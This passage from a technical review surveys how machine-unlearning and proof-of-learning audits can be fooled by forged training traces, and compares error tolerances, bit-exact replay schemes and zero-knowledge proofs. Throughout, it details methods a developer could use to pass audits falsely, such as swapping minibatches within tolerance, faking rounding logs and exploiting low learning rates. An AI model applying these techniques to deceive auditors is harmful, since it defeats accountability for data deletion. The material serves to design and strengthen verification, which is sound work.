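Thudi and colleagues concluded from their forgeries that a training trace can't prove unlearning. Later measurements weaken that argument considerably for float32 training. An owner who uses the known forging methods will probably fail at one of the early steps, provided the verifier checks those steps and has measured the honest error on suitable hardware. Suliman and colleagues go further and say that recomputation with an accurately chosen tolerance is enough to establish a model's training data. That claim seems too strong, because it relies on the failure of a few attacks that were not designed to stay below a measured honest error.

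Traces are also weaker evidence in bfloat16, where some single replacements were as close as honest reruns, and large minibatches should make them even closer. The experiments used networks with at most 5.7 million weights, and nobody appears to have published comparable forging tests on a large language model trained with Adam. Honest reruns of such a model differ more, but Adam can magnify forging errors in the same way as rounding errors, so it isn't clear whether the forger or the auditor would benefit.

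Protection also varies from person to person. An unusual record is hard to remove from a trace by forgery, while a record that resembles many others is less protected but probably also had less influence on the model.

Other forms of verification also have problems. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) write that no existing method is both broadly applicable and accurate. Most methods that work on ordinary model services examine only the model's outputs, and they fooled such checks about 97 percent of the time without removing what the model had learned internally. Replaying a trace is a more direct test, but the developer must have kept the training records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* and other papers describe attacks on these records that do not rely on forging individual minibatches.

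### Disputes over what was in the training data

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* argues that a forged trace would raise reasonable doubt about a membership inference result, so an accuser could not "go-to-court" with that result. The argument applies only to contested claims about finished models. It does not apply when a developer privately runs the same tests before release to measure how much the model leaks, because the developer does not need to convince anyone else of the result.

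The developer also loses this defense if the verifier rejects the trace because its errors are too large. But the rejection doesn't prove that the record was in the training data, since an honest trace from unfamiliar hardware could fail for the same reason.

The developer may not need a forgery. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference is usually too weak to support an accusation. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that never used the record. Measuring that would require similar models trained without the record, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model.

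Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce the disputed data, watermarking data before publication, or planting special examples called canaries. Canaries that are unlike the rest of the data would probably be hard to forge away, like other outliers. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* suggests that membership inference also identifies unusual records better than ordinary ones. Forgery therefore works best on ordinary records, where the accuser's evidence is already weakest.

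## What error tolerance can a verifier defend?

Whether a forgery succeeds depends on the verifier's tolerance, ε. A verifier who sets ε to zero rejects every approximate forgery, but also rejects honest developers whose calculations the verifier's equipment can't reproduce exactly. Researchers disagree about how to handle this tradeoff.

### The argument for accepting no error

Baluta argues that training is a fixed calculation once the developer has chosen the random seeds, so an honest verifier "has no motivation to accept" two updates as equal unless they agree in every bit. A verifier might tolerate a small difference because it might come from hardware or software, or because an approximate match might be good enough for the purpose, but Baluta rejects both reasons because small errors grow during training. However, honest rounding errors also grow.

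Baluta also sets hardware differences aside when describing the audit, and defines exact forgery only for fixed-point numbers. The training runs, however, used floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of addition affects the result. If a trace lists the right examples but not the order in which the machine added their gradients, a verifier with ε = 0 could reject the true minibatch.

Suliman and colleagues consider a tolerance of zero unrealistic as a general rule, but think some high-stakes uses, such as medical models, may require it. For other uses, they propose a tolerance no larger than the honest error the verifier has measured. Thudi and colleagues assume that a verifier can never use a tolerance of zero, and leave open what the tolerance should be.

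A tolerance of zero seems right if the verifier has the original equipment and has confirmed that honest steps reproduce exactly on it. Otherwise the verifier has to accept some error and should be able to justify the amount with measurements. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), accepting approximate matches can also let an operator hide messages in a model's outputs or run unreported computations.

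### Two kinds of mistake

Raising the error tolerance ε makes a verifier less likely to reject an honest step but more likely to accept a forged one.

Suliman and colleagues use LeNet to illustrate the problem. A verifier measures errors of about 10⁻⁸ in honest training on an RTX 4090 and sets the tolerance ε to that value. An honest developer then submits a trace from a Tesla V100. Errors between these two GPUs can reach 10⁻⁶, so the verifier rejects the trace.

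The example's 10⁻⁸ figure comes from runs with auto-tuning and its 10⁻⁶ figure from deterministic mode, but in both settings, a tolerance based on one GPU is too strict for the other GPU.

The table covers the step with the largest honest error, treating the reported orders of magnitude as exact. The last column gives the largest distance between the gradients of a deleted example and its replacement that still passes, before rounding. This distance is εb/η, where the minibatch size b is 100 and the learning rate η is 0.01.

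| ε | Honest rerun, same GPU, auto-tuning | Honest rerun, other GPU, auto-tuning | Honest rerun, other GPU, deterministic mode | Gradient mismatch allowed for one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | 0 |
| 10⁻⁸ | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | 0.01 |

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the verifier accepts all three honest developers, but forging is also easier because the verifier allows a hundred times as much error as at 10⁻⁸. Any two examples whose gradients are both shorter than 0.005 can then replace each other, regardless of the gradients' directions.

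A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is also about the size of the best forging errors that Thudi and colleagues reported. They used larger minibatches, of 1,000 examples, and started from checkpoints saved at the end of an epoch, so they probably missed the first steps of training, when gradients are largest. Suliman and colleagues ran tests across all of training, and replacing a whole LeNet minibatch gave errors of at least about 10⁻⁴. A verifier who allows 10⁻⁶ would therefore accept some forged steps, but probably not a whole trace forged this way.

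In bfloat16 the two kinds of error overlap much more. Forgeries that replaced one example in 100 had at most about ten times the honest error, so a verifier who set the tolerance at ten times the honest error to leave a safety margin would accept nearly all of them.

A verifier using a different GPU from the trainer might need a larger error tolerance, ε. If the change of GPU raised LeNet's bfloat16 error of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ by a factor of 10 to 100, ε would have to be between 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.6 × 10⁻³. At the upper end, the verifier would accept many forgeries that replaced the whole minibatch. That factor is only a guess for bfloat16, since the cross-GPU measurements appear to be for float32.

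### Calibrating on honest reruns

Suliman concludes in the thesis that "informed verifiers" can detect forgeries. An informed verifier needs good measurements of honest error for the developer's setup.

Before anyone requests a deletion, the developer should declare the training hardware, software versions, number format, minibatch size and whether deterministic mode was on. After a request, a dishonest developer has a reason to lie. For example, a developer who trained LeNet on an RTX 4090 in deterministic mode could claim to have used a V100. A verifier with only an RTX 4090 might then allow an error of 10⁻⁶ instead of zero.

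The verifier can detect this lie from the trace. In the earlier MNIST example, the owner forges only 20 of 12,000 steps. If the others reproduce exactly on an RTX 4090, the claim about the V100 is almost certainly false, and the 20 forged steps stand out. The owner could try to hide them by adding a little noise to every checkpoint, so the verifier should also compare the typical error with what the declared equipment normally produces. This method works less well for large deletions, because forged steps may outnumber honest ones.

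The verifier then reruns honest steps on matching equipment and sets ε from the largest errors. Suliman and colleagues report the largest error in ten reruns, which is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude but a risky tolerance. If all reruns are equally likely to contain the largest error, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the first ten. A verifier who set ε to the largest error from the first ten would therefore wrongly reject about 9 percent of honest traces. After m reruns the rate is 1/(m + 1), so reducing it to 1 percent takes 99 reruns.

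Doing 99 reruns is practical for LeNet but not for a large language model, where the verifier would have to rerun a sample of steps and add a safety margin. One margin is unlikely to suit every model. In the mixed-precision tests by Suliman and colleagues, the reported spread around the largest error was 1.5 percent of that error for VGG-mini in float16, but 60 percent for the transformer.

The verifier can also retest any step that fails. With auto-tuning on, an honest step that failed because of an unusual order of additions will probably pass on another try, while a forged minibatch has the wrong gradient every time. In deterministic mode, retesting on the same GPU doesn't help because it repeats the same computation exactly.

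### A calibrated scheme for inference

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, calibrated tolerances in more detail for inference, where a customer wants to check that a remote computer ran the agreed model. They set a separate tolerance for each operator (a single operation such as a matrix multiplication). They ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU, in float32 with deterministic settings, and compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs.

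For each output, they recorded the distribution of absolute and relative errors across its numbers, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. They kept the largest value at each percentile across all inputs and pairs of GPUs, then multiplied it by three as a safety margin. The estimates were stable as they added inputs, but the published stability figures cover only the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, while wrongful rejections depend more on the largest errors.

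Yao and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs caused no disputes. They also simulated an attacker who knew the tolerances and tried to change a model's answer by making small errors throughout the calculation. The attacker never succeeded, even when the tolerances were doubled or tripled.

Even with no false alarms in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If a training verifier had that rate per step, it would produce about 36 false alarms over the 12,000 steps of the MNIST trace.

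Yao and colleagues also tested limits derived from floating-point theory, which need no calibration. When a machine adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. This limit holds for every order of addition, so it never excludes an honest sum. But rounding errors partly cancel in practice, and for the two language models in the study, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

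That slack let the attacker change the answer in up to 58.6 percent of attempts on the language model BERT-large and up to 12.6 percent on another, Qwen3-8B, under the worst-case limits. A tighter limit, which allows for errors cancelling out and holds with at least 99.93 percent probability, reduced these rates to zero and 2.4 percent. A verifier who chose a very generous ε to avoid accusing honest developers would run a similar risk.

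These success rates don't carry over to forging, because the attacker in these tests wanted a different answer, and a forger wants to list different data. But a training verifier could also test against an attacker who knows the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues tested forging methods that simply looked for the smallest error they could find. A useful report on a tolerance would include which attacks the verifier tried, how many examples each one replaced, and at what stage of training, since the acceptance rate depends heavily on all of these.

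The two error rates also affect how large a penalty has to be. Let d be the probability that the verifier catches a cheater, and f the probability that the verifier wrongly penalizes an honest developer. In the economic model that Yao and colleagues use, honesty is the better choice only if

penalty > (money saved by cheating) / (d − f)

Suppose an owner saves $1 million by forging a trace instead of retraining. If d is 5 percent, the penalty must exceed $25 million when f is 1 percent and $100 million when f is 4 percent. If f is as high as d, no penalty is large enough.

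A law or technical standard could specify how to calibrate ε and what error rates are acceptable, because no single ε would be sensible for all models. Even in the small networks that Suliman and colleagues tested, the largest honest error on one GPU ranged from zero for LeNet in deterministic mode to about 6 × 10⁻⁴ for VGG-mini in bfloat16.

### Where the error falls

A single Euclidean distance is simple, but it ignores how the error is distributed over the weights. LeNet-5's last layer has 850 of the network's 61,706 weights, so if an honest error of 10⁻⁶ were spread evenly over the network, the last layer's share would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A forgery with an error of 10⁻⁶ entirely in the last layer would pass a test of the total distance, even though its error would be more than eight times that layer's normal error.

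A verifier could also measure the largest difference in any single weight. Baluta uses this measure alongside Euclidean distance to compare gradients. This measure would catch a concentrated error but could miss one spread thinly over thousands of weights. The percentiles that Yao and colleagues use can detect both.

Yao and colleagues tested their operator-level limits only on inference. Using such limits in a training audit would require the owner to record the result of every operation in a step, which would make the trace much larger. If the owner calculated the forged minibatch's gradient honestly, the verifier would find no mismatch until the last operation, the weight update, where the recorded new weights would not follow from the gradient. The only honest error in that operation is the rounding of each weight, so its limit could be much stricter than one for the whole step. The owner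 could spread the mismatch over earlier operations, but each of those would have its own limit.

In a deletion case, the verifier can also look for traces of a particular example, because the person who requested the deletion can supply it. If the owner replaced that example, the error should point partly along the example's gradient. Rounding errors point in roughly random directions, and in 61,706 dimensions, only about 1/248 of a random error's length lies along any given direction. For an honest bfloat16 error of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, that component is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

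Suppose the deleted example's gradient has a length of 0.1 and its replacement's is close to zero. With 100 examples per minibatch, the forging error is 10⁻⁵. This is well below the total honest error but nearly 40 times the honest error along the direction of the deleted example's gradient, so a verifier who checked that direction could probably detect it. The verifier's advantage would be smaller if rounding errors tended to fall along certain directions. A forger who expected this test could also look for a replacement whose gradient matched along the direction being checked.

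### Tolerances that follow the size of the update

A fixed tolerance ε is too loose when updates are small. With LeNet's bfloat16 tolerance of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 0.01, the update is smaller than ε once the norm of the average gradient falls below 0.0066. The verifier would then accept a minibatch that produced no update.

Fang and colleagues built an attack on proof-of-learning that exploits this weakness. As Suliman and colleagues describe it, the attacker invents a series of checkpoints and declares a learning rate so low that every step falls within ε, whatever the data. They note that such a low rate may look suspicious and that the attacker must know ε in advance. Keeping ε secret would give little protection, though, because an owner with similar equipment could estimate it by running the same calibration.

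A verifier could avoid the problem by making the tolerance depend on the size of the recorded update:

εₜ = a + c‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖

The constant a covers rounding in the stored weights, and c covers rounding in the gradient calculation. With a = 10⁻⁷ and c = 0.01, an early update of length 0.01 has a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴. A later update of length 10⁻⁵ has a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times stricter than the fixed value of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵.

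This could be too strict for some honest steps. If the examples in a minibatch have large gradients that nearly cancel, the update is small but the rounding errors may not be. The verifier would therefore have to choose a and c from measurements, as with a fixed ε.

The verifier could instead measure honest errors separately for each stage of training. Suliman and colleagues compared forgeries throughout training with the largest honest error from any step. If honest bfloat16 errors shrink along with gradients, that comparison makes late forgeries look closer to honest training than they are. Some single replacements that seemed as close as an honest rerun may have had errors well above the honest level at their own step, and a verifier who calibrated by stage could reject them.

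## Can a verifier do without a tolerance?

A verifier can set ε to zero only if an honest recomputation reproduces the recorded weights bit for bit. Deterministic mode can achieve this on one type of GPU, but its results often change on another. Several research teams have developed methods that avoid this problem, with overhead ranging from a few percent of training time to many times the original work.

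### A fixed order of operations

The approach with the least overhead is for the verifier to use the same type of hardware and software as the developer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a leading Chinese language model, describes deterministic routines for the whole of training, which add minimal overhead and were built partly for debugging. *CertiSum* lists a 2 percent slowdown for deterministic training with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for large models. Large developers may therefore already be able to repeat their own steps exactly. An outside verifier would need the same GPUs and software, and usually the same division of work among the GPUs.

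*Verde* removes the dependence on GPU type with a library called RepOps. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps fixes the order in which a GPU adds the terms within each entry, but the GPU can compute different entries in any order because they don't affect each other. The fixed order leaves parts of the GPU idle. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps on an A100 GPU and 374 percent longer on a T4, which has less memory. This version of RepOps supported only float32 and one GPU at a time.

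Donaghy and colleagues used a later version to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. They also fixed the order in which the GPUs combined their gradients, and computed each random number from a seed and a position instead of using each chip's own generator. Anyone can replay a step on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU, then compare a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result with the published one.

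Training was five to seven times slower than with standard software. The team did most matrix multiplications in 8-bit integers to limit the slowdown, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a bfloat16 comparison run.

Replaying a step is also slow. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, which is about 22 minutes on one. The team published a hash for every step but a checkpoint only every 100 steps, so a verifier may have to replay up to 100 steps, which would take one GPU about 37 hours. Errors could grow over those steps in an approximate check, but not in a bit-exact replay. Replaying the whole run would take one GPU more than three and a half years, so the team proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps.

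To forge a step of OPEN-1B's training, a minibatch has to reproduce both the weights and Adam's running averages, because the hashes cover both. The team kept the averages in float32, so the forged minibatch needs almost exactly the right gradient for every weight. Matching the weights alone could be easier, since they are in bfloat16 with no float32 master copy. By the end of training, the learning rate was 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than half the bfloat16 spacing near 0.02 (6.1 × 10⁻⁵). A typical Adam update would then leave a weight of 0.02 unchanged, whatever the minibatch.

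### Sums that never round

A fixed order isn't enough in very low precision, because chip makers round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* avoids the problem by making sums exact.

The method uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format that groups numbers into blocks of 32. Each number is a small value, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, times a power of two that the whole block shares. The products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of a common unit. Float32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴. If the products' absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding, and every order of addition gives the same bits.

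The software finds an upper limit for this total by multiplying the largest entry in one row of numbers by the sum of the absolute values in the other. If the limit is low enough, the software keeps the GPU's fast result. Otherwise it tries tighter limits or recomputes the sum exactly. On a collection of educational web pages, 99.2 percent of the sums in matrix multiplications needed no more than 24 bits.

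The team trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using one GPU and then four. With the exact version, the weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit, and changing the number of GPUs during training made no difference. With the manufacturers' standard matrix routines, the losses on the two brands differed from the first step onward, by up to 13 percent on the web pages.

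Exact addition can also help a forger by turning an algebraically exact forgery into a bit-exact one, as it does for Forgery A in the three-digit example.

### Copying another machine's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let the two GPUs add in different orders but make them round the same way. The trainer rounds each layer's 64-bit results to 32 bits and records the rounding direction where the verifier might need it.

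Suppose the trainer and the verifier both compute with extra digits and then round to three. The trainer gets 1.00501, which rounds up to 1.01, and the verifier gets 1.00499, which rounds down to 1.00. If the trainer records "up", the verifier can round up too and also store 1.01. But if the trainer gets 1.01001 and the verifier gets 1.00999, both results already round to 1.01, the trainer's down and the verifier's up. Copying "down" would wrongly give the verifier 1.00. The trainer therefore records "ignore" when a result is very close to a three-digit number.

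With this method, full training of ResNet-50 and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million weights) gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. For ResNet-50, the trainer recorded about 456 million rounding decisions per step, and the verifier needed about 25 of them. The compressed log took up 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for 100 epochs. *Verde* objects that the method assumes, without any guarantee, that differences between GPUs always stay within the extra digits.

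A forger could also manipulate the log. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the verifier's GPU and chooses the rounding direction in every close case. With 25 close cases, one step could produce 2²⁵, or about 34 million, different results. They argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor.

They assume that the verifier follows the log only when its own value is close to the halfway point, but their correction rule doesn't check this. The rule uses only the log entry and the direction in which the verifier's value rounded. A forger could fill the log with false entries and shift millions of intermediate results, each by up to one float32 step. This might turn a forgery that is already within rounding error into an exact match. The verifier should reject any correction where its own value wasn't close to the halfway point, and any step that needs far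 more than the usual 25 corrections.

Two members of the same team later helped develop a method that needs no log. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix hardware to work out how it rounds. For example, in 16-bit multiplication, the A100 generation adds eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight, while the newer H100 generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit. A program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random tests. The developer can train as usual and only has to report which GPU it used.

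Badash and colleagues have not yet combined these matrix multiplications into a full model, and their method does not cover attention or convolution. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports bit-exact emulation of whole language models across several NVIDIA GPUs, but only for inference.

The table compares the trainer's time with that of the ordinary version each team used as a baseline.

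| Method | Largest model tested | Hardware covered | Trainer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, float32 (*Verde*) | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning only | NVIDIA GPUs | 2.3 times |
| Fixed order, mostly 8-bit (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion, full training | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| Exact sums, 4-bit (*CertiSum*) | 8 billion, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 1.1 to 1.6 times for larger inputs |
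| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million, fine-tuning | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Emulation (Badash and colleagues) | Matrix multiplications only | Three generations of NVIDIA GPU | No added time |

### Whole numbers inside a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. These proofs work with whole numbers, and floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to prove, so developers usually convert everything to fixed point. Addition is then exact, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the additions or the type of GPU.

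Rounding after a multiplication takes more care. To divide 1,234 by 100, the developer supplies a quotient of 12 and a remainder of 34. The proof must establish that 12 × 100 + 34 = 1,234 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. Without the second condition, a forger could supply 13 and −66 instead, and so choose the rounded result.

In zkUnlearner, Wang and colleagues' system, data owners first commit to their data, which fixes it without revealing it. The developer commits to a list with one bit per example, 0 for deleted and 1 for kept, and multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by its bit. A bit set to 0 stays 0 in every later list, so a deleted example cannot return. After a deletion request, the developer retrains the model and proves the training steps.

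The proof requires every new checkpoint to follow exactly from its minibatch, so the verifier needs no tolerance for the arithmetic. In Wang and colleagues' definition of forgery, ε instead measures how closely the gradient of a permitted minibatch matches the gradient of one that contains a deleted example. A developer could search for a close match, train on it, and prove the step truthfully, but the deleted example would still have influenced the model.

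The definition also covers some harmless cases, because the imitated minibatch can be any size. Removing one example from a dataset of 1,024 barely changes the average gradient. An honest developer who trained on the other 1,023 as a single batch could therefore count as an approximate forger.

Wang and colleagues draw the minibatches with a verifiable random function to prevent deliberate imitation. The function uses the developer's secret key to produce random-looking numbers and a proof that they are correct. Suppose each possible minibatch of ten had a 10⁻¹² chance of being a close imitation. A developer free to choose the minibatches would almost certainly find one, but a random epoch would have only about a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of including one.

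This works only if the developer cannot influence the draw. The developer holds the secret key, so it can calculate the random numbers in advance and put chosen examples in the positions that will be drawn. To prevent this, the function's input should include a public random number that appears only after the developer has committed to the dataset. The published sampling formula also needs a small correction. It divides by one less than the number of examples and takes the remainder, so one example can never be drawn.

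Their second measure deals with gradient replicas, which can imitate a deleted example in any minibatch. The developer must prove whether each example's gradient is within a threshold ξ of the deleted example's, which again requires choosing a tolerance. With ξ at zero, the check misses near copies, but a larger ξ may flag every example late in training, when most gradients are close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the replicas too, but acknowledge that this could violate other owners' rights and that a malicious owner could abuse it.

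The tests covered single training steps with up to 50 examples. For a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, which has about 40 weights, a proof took 0.94 seconds to generate and 0.2 seconds to check, and was 192 bytes long. Replica detection took another 0.62 seconds in a linear regression. The proof system, Groth16, also needs a trusted setup, which took 8.9 seconds. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could prove false statements.

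Other systems handle larger networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second of proving per update for a network with 10 million weights and 64 examples per minibatch. Kaizen (2024) is much slower. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that it takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image network, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a simplified version with 10 million weights and 16 images per minibatch. At 15 minutes per step, proving the 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B would take 2.3 years, even if that model were no bigger than the simplified VGG-11. Kaizen's proofs stay short, however. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each proof covers the current step and the validity of the previous proof, so the final proof doesn't grow with the length of training.

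For language models, researchers usually prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only small add-on matrices, at about 17 to 31 seconds per step. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of a large model's training. Their system instead proves the finished model's loss on text the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds. This proof doesn't establish which minibatches the developer used, so it cannot be used to detect a forged trace.

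### Do cheaper number formats bring back exact matches?

Proofs often take less computation with fewer bits, but a coarse format gives the forger a wider range of values that round to the required result. Fixed-point numbers have the same spacing everywhere, so small weights don't get the finer spacing that floating point gives them.

The table applies the earlier LeNet-5 estimate to fixed-point arithmetic. It assumes a learning rate of 0.01 and a forging error of 10⁻⁶ spread evenly over all 61,706 weights. It counts only the final rounding of the weights.

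| Bits after the binary point | Spacing | Update vanishes if the gradient is below | Chance that the forgery matches every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.2 | 94% |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 | 36% |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 1 in 12 million |
| 26 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Practically zero |

Nobody appears to have measured how often such matches occur in a proof system. Wang and colleagues don't test this or say how many bits they keep after the binary point. Their proof system works with numbers of about 256 bits, so it could use a fine scale. The closest evidence is Baluta's low-precision test of LeNet-5, but it compared total gradients, not the weights after rounding.

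A developer could address this by committing to the exact total gradient before rounding it into the weights. A forged minibatch would then have to match that total as well. If the test for independent gradients succeeded in the same fixed-point format, no other selection from the tested pool could match the total. A simple experiment would be to run the known forging attacks on a small network at several precisions and count the exact matches.

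### True calculations, misleading records

A verifier that sets the tolerance ε to zero rejects every approximate forgery of a recorded step, including the bfloat16 replacements that came as close to the recorded result as an honest rerun did. But a record can be misleading even if all its calculations are correct.

A duplicate is still the simplest case, and it can give the same bits under all of these methods. OPEN-1B was designed so that no document appears twice, but Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates shared by two of their web collections, so the text of a page deleted from one could remain in the other.

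A developer could also cheat before the record begins, by training on the hidden data and presenting the result as random starting weights. Every later step would replay perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues prevent this by generating the starting weights from a published seed, so a verifier can check them.

During training, a developer could choose permitted minibatches that imitate the hidden data, as in the attack that Wang and colleagues try to prevent. This takes at least as much compute as honest training, so it wouldn't appeal to an owner who only wants to avoid retraining, but it might to a developer who plans from the start to use copyrighted work without admitting it.

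OPEN-1B's data system gives a developer little freedom to choose minibatches. The seed and the list of data files determine every minibatch, and the system joins all the documents into one stream before cutting it into pieces of equal length. Removing one document therefore shifts all the text after it, so the developer can't change one minibatch and keep the rest. The developer could try other seeds, but each one changes almost every minibatch.

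If the developer published hashes during the original training, a verifier could detect many forged deletions without recomputing anything. A forged retraining record copies the old checkpoints, so its hashes match the old ones. In a real retraining, the checkpoints would normally start to differ from the old ones at the first step that used the deleted example, unless a duplicate took its place. The forger could disguise the copy by adding a little noise to the checkpoints, but then the steps would fail a bit-exact replay.
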